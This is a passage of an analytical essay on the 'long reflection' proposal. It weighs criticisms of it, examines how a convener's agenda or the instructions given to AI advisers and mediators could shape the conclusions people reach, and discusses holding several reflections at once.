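Their main argument about the long reflection is that an economy growing by 3 per cent a year becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years, so a 200-year reflection could prepare for such a change only by first preventing it. They wonder whether this would require bans on AI development and space settlement. If a long reflection instead means only that people debate what is valuable and revise their views, liberal societies have been holding one for centuries, and it is unclear what its supporters want to add.

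Goldstein and Salib also consider handing the task to a superintelligent AI, which might do millions of years' worth of human thinking in an hour. But if most people rejected its conclusions, forcing them to obey would be illiberal, and letting the AI argue its case like anyone else might change very little.

The growth argument is strongest against MacAskill's early picture of a long pause and weaker against Ord's version, in which ordinary life and most progress would continue. But an economy 360 times as large would surely give many more people the means to take irreversible steps, so even Ord's version would need someone with the power to stop them.

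Goldstein and Salib use a numerical example to argue against viatopia, which MacAskill formally defines as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. In their example, a small group with good morals could seize power and end democracy, with a 20 per cent chance of reaching 50 per cent of the best possible value. A liberal society would reach 45 per cent for certain. The seizure of power has an expected value of only 10 per cent, but it offers the only chance of a formal viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are not sure which course viatopians would recommend.

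MacAskill's support for spreading power suggests that he would choose the liberal society, so the example is a better argument against using the threshold as a goal than against his recommendations. But a convener who aimed for the threshold could use it to justify taking control.

Goldstein and Salib's own approach leaves some of the same power in place. They think dividing resources into clear, medium-sized private holdings tends to work best, even if whoever arrives first keeps what they find, because owners can then trade. Applied to space, this would make settlement the default before anyone had debated whether to settle. Trade can correct a bad first division only for those who can buy and sell, which excludes animals and people not yet born. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that locked-in values may be more worrying if welfare is something other than getting what one prefers.

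Some critics object to the people who would convene the reflection. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a Crooked Timber blog post about MacAskill's book, argues that he and his movement claim to legislate for humanity without its consent. It adds that most of his own examples of long-lasting values came from conquest.

One supporter's plan gives this complaint some force. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) treats public agreement mainly as something to win. Arel wants to persuade people to hold a reflection, ensure that humanity acts on whatever strategy the reflection produces, and meanwhile "gently encourage" society to converge. If the organisers encourage people to agree, their agreement is weaker evidence that the arguments were good.

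### Whether a search for truth needs an agenda

Supporters can answer that the voting theorems describe people with fixed preferences, whereas participants in a long reflection would be looking for the truth. If good arguments eventually persuade everyone, participants will reach the same conclusion whatever agenda the convener sets.

In ideal conditions, the order in which participants hear arguments does not affect their conclusions. Suppose a participant thinks settling space is equally likely to be good or bad, then hears four arguments. Two favour settlement and multiply the odds that it is good by 4 and by 3. The other two multiply the odds by 1/2 and by 1/12. Each argument changes the odds by the same factor regardless of what the participant heard before it. Together they halve the odds, so the participant ends up giving settlement a one-in-three chance of being good, whatever the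 order.

| Arguments heard so far | Chance that settlement is good, favourable arguments first | Chance that settlement is good, unfavourable arguments first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 80% | 8% |
| Two | 92% | 4% |
| Three | 86% | 11% |
| Four | 33% | 33% |

A convener who controls only the order of the arguments has no lasting influence here, but one who can also stop the discussion after two arguments can leave the participant nearly certain of either answer, even though the participant weighed both arguments correctly. Someone who suspected the convener's motives could allow for missing arguments but would have to guess how strong they were. The participant is also most confident halfway through, so confidence alone is not a good reason to stop.

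People's starting views also matter. Someone who begins 90 per cent sure that settlement is good and hears all four arguments ends up 82 per cent sure. The two participants now disagree about whether to go, though neither has reasoned badly. If they have to act before further arguments bring them to agreement, they must vote, bargain or accept the default, and the convener's choice of procedure matters again.

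The defence therefore holds if arguments lead people to the same conclusion from any starting point and nobody ends debate on a question early. MacAskill himself now doubts the first condition. He told 80,000 Hours that people may not want to reflect, may start from intuitions that mislead them however well they reason, or may shield themselves from arguments that threaten their faith. He thinks the most likely failure is that people accept a moral argument and then do nothing about it. He can imagine large parts of humanity converging, but he can also imagine all eight billion people ending up with quite different views.

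He puts more hope in trade between moral views. People who care mainly about Earth could look after what is nearby while others filled distant star systems with happy lives, and each side might get 99.99 per cent of what it wanted. Agreement on values would then matter much less. However, people can trade only what they already hold, so the initial division matters a great deal. A chair who could keep proposing new divisions would also have the power that Ali and colleagues found in their model of side payments.

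It is also unclear whether people would keep reasoning well for centuries. In the comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Wei Dai pointed out that today's standards of reasoning spread largely through conquest and competition. Without that pressure, they might drift as people adopt beliefs to impress one another. Dai thought that bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that the loss would be about 20 per cent and saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* also raises the concern that limits on physical progress could weaken rationality and moral progress. These are guesses, but if Dai is even partly right, extra time would not reliably correct a convener's early influence.

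### Several reflections at once

Humanity could test a convener's influence by holding several independent reflections under different conveners. Suppose five groups answer the same yes-or-no question. If each answer depended only on its convener's bias, and the biases were as random as coin tosses, all five groups would agree one time in 16. Ten groups would all agree one time in 512. Agreement would be good evidence that the conveners had not determined the answer. Assigning participants to groups by lot would make disagreement easier to interpret, because the groups would not differ systematically in their members.

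This reasoning fails if the groups share a source of bias. They might all use the same AI adviser, or the same government might have picked every convener. Each group should also record its answer before seeing the others', or their agreement could simply reflect one persuasive early report.

Christiano suggests that people who fear manipulation could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. But they could not learn from one another during that time, and they might struggle to reunite because either side could have become hostile. If the groups had left for distant parts of space, they might never be able to compare their answers.

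Someone would also have to decide what happens if the groups disagree. If an irreversible step needed every group's approval, a convener could block it by controlling just one group. The groups could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how many must approve, although a lower threshold would make it easier to take the step by mistake.

### Who instructs the AI advisers

MacAskill expects people to hand over more and more of their decisions to AI. He told 80,000 Hours that a few people at a handful of companies currently decide how these systems behave. He would like AI to help people reflect on their own values without promoting a particular moral theory. Even advice of that kind involves choosing which considerations to raise and in what order. If billions of people consulted the same system, its developer would in effect choose the considerations that the whole reflection started from.

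He has suggested two partial remedies. If several democracies developed superintelligence together, they could jointly write its instructions, which would make it less likely to serve one head of state. In *How to make the future better*, he also recommends giving citizens wide access to superintelligent advisers for good advice on keeping power democratically distributed. This would make it harder for officials to mislead the public, but the advice would not vary much if all the advisers had similar instructions.

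Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested an AI mediator. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues asked members of small groups to write down their opinions on public policy questions. The system drafted several statements that the group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them, and used a voting rule to pick one. Members then criticised the statement and the system revised it. The 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views often moved closer together.

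This is good evidence that AI can draft compromises that people like. But the researchers chose the questions, trained the system and picked the voting rule, and the AI had the same drafting power as the Philadelphia committee on electing the president. We learn less about whether a mediator with different instructions could have led the same people to a different agreement. A convener could test this by giving similar groups mediators from different developers and comparing the results. The convener could also prevent developers from tailoring a mediator to a particular group by having them publish and fix its instructions before mediators are assigned by lot.
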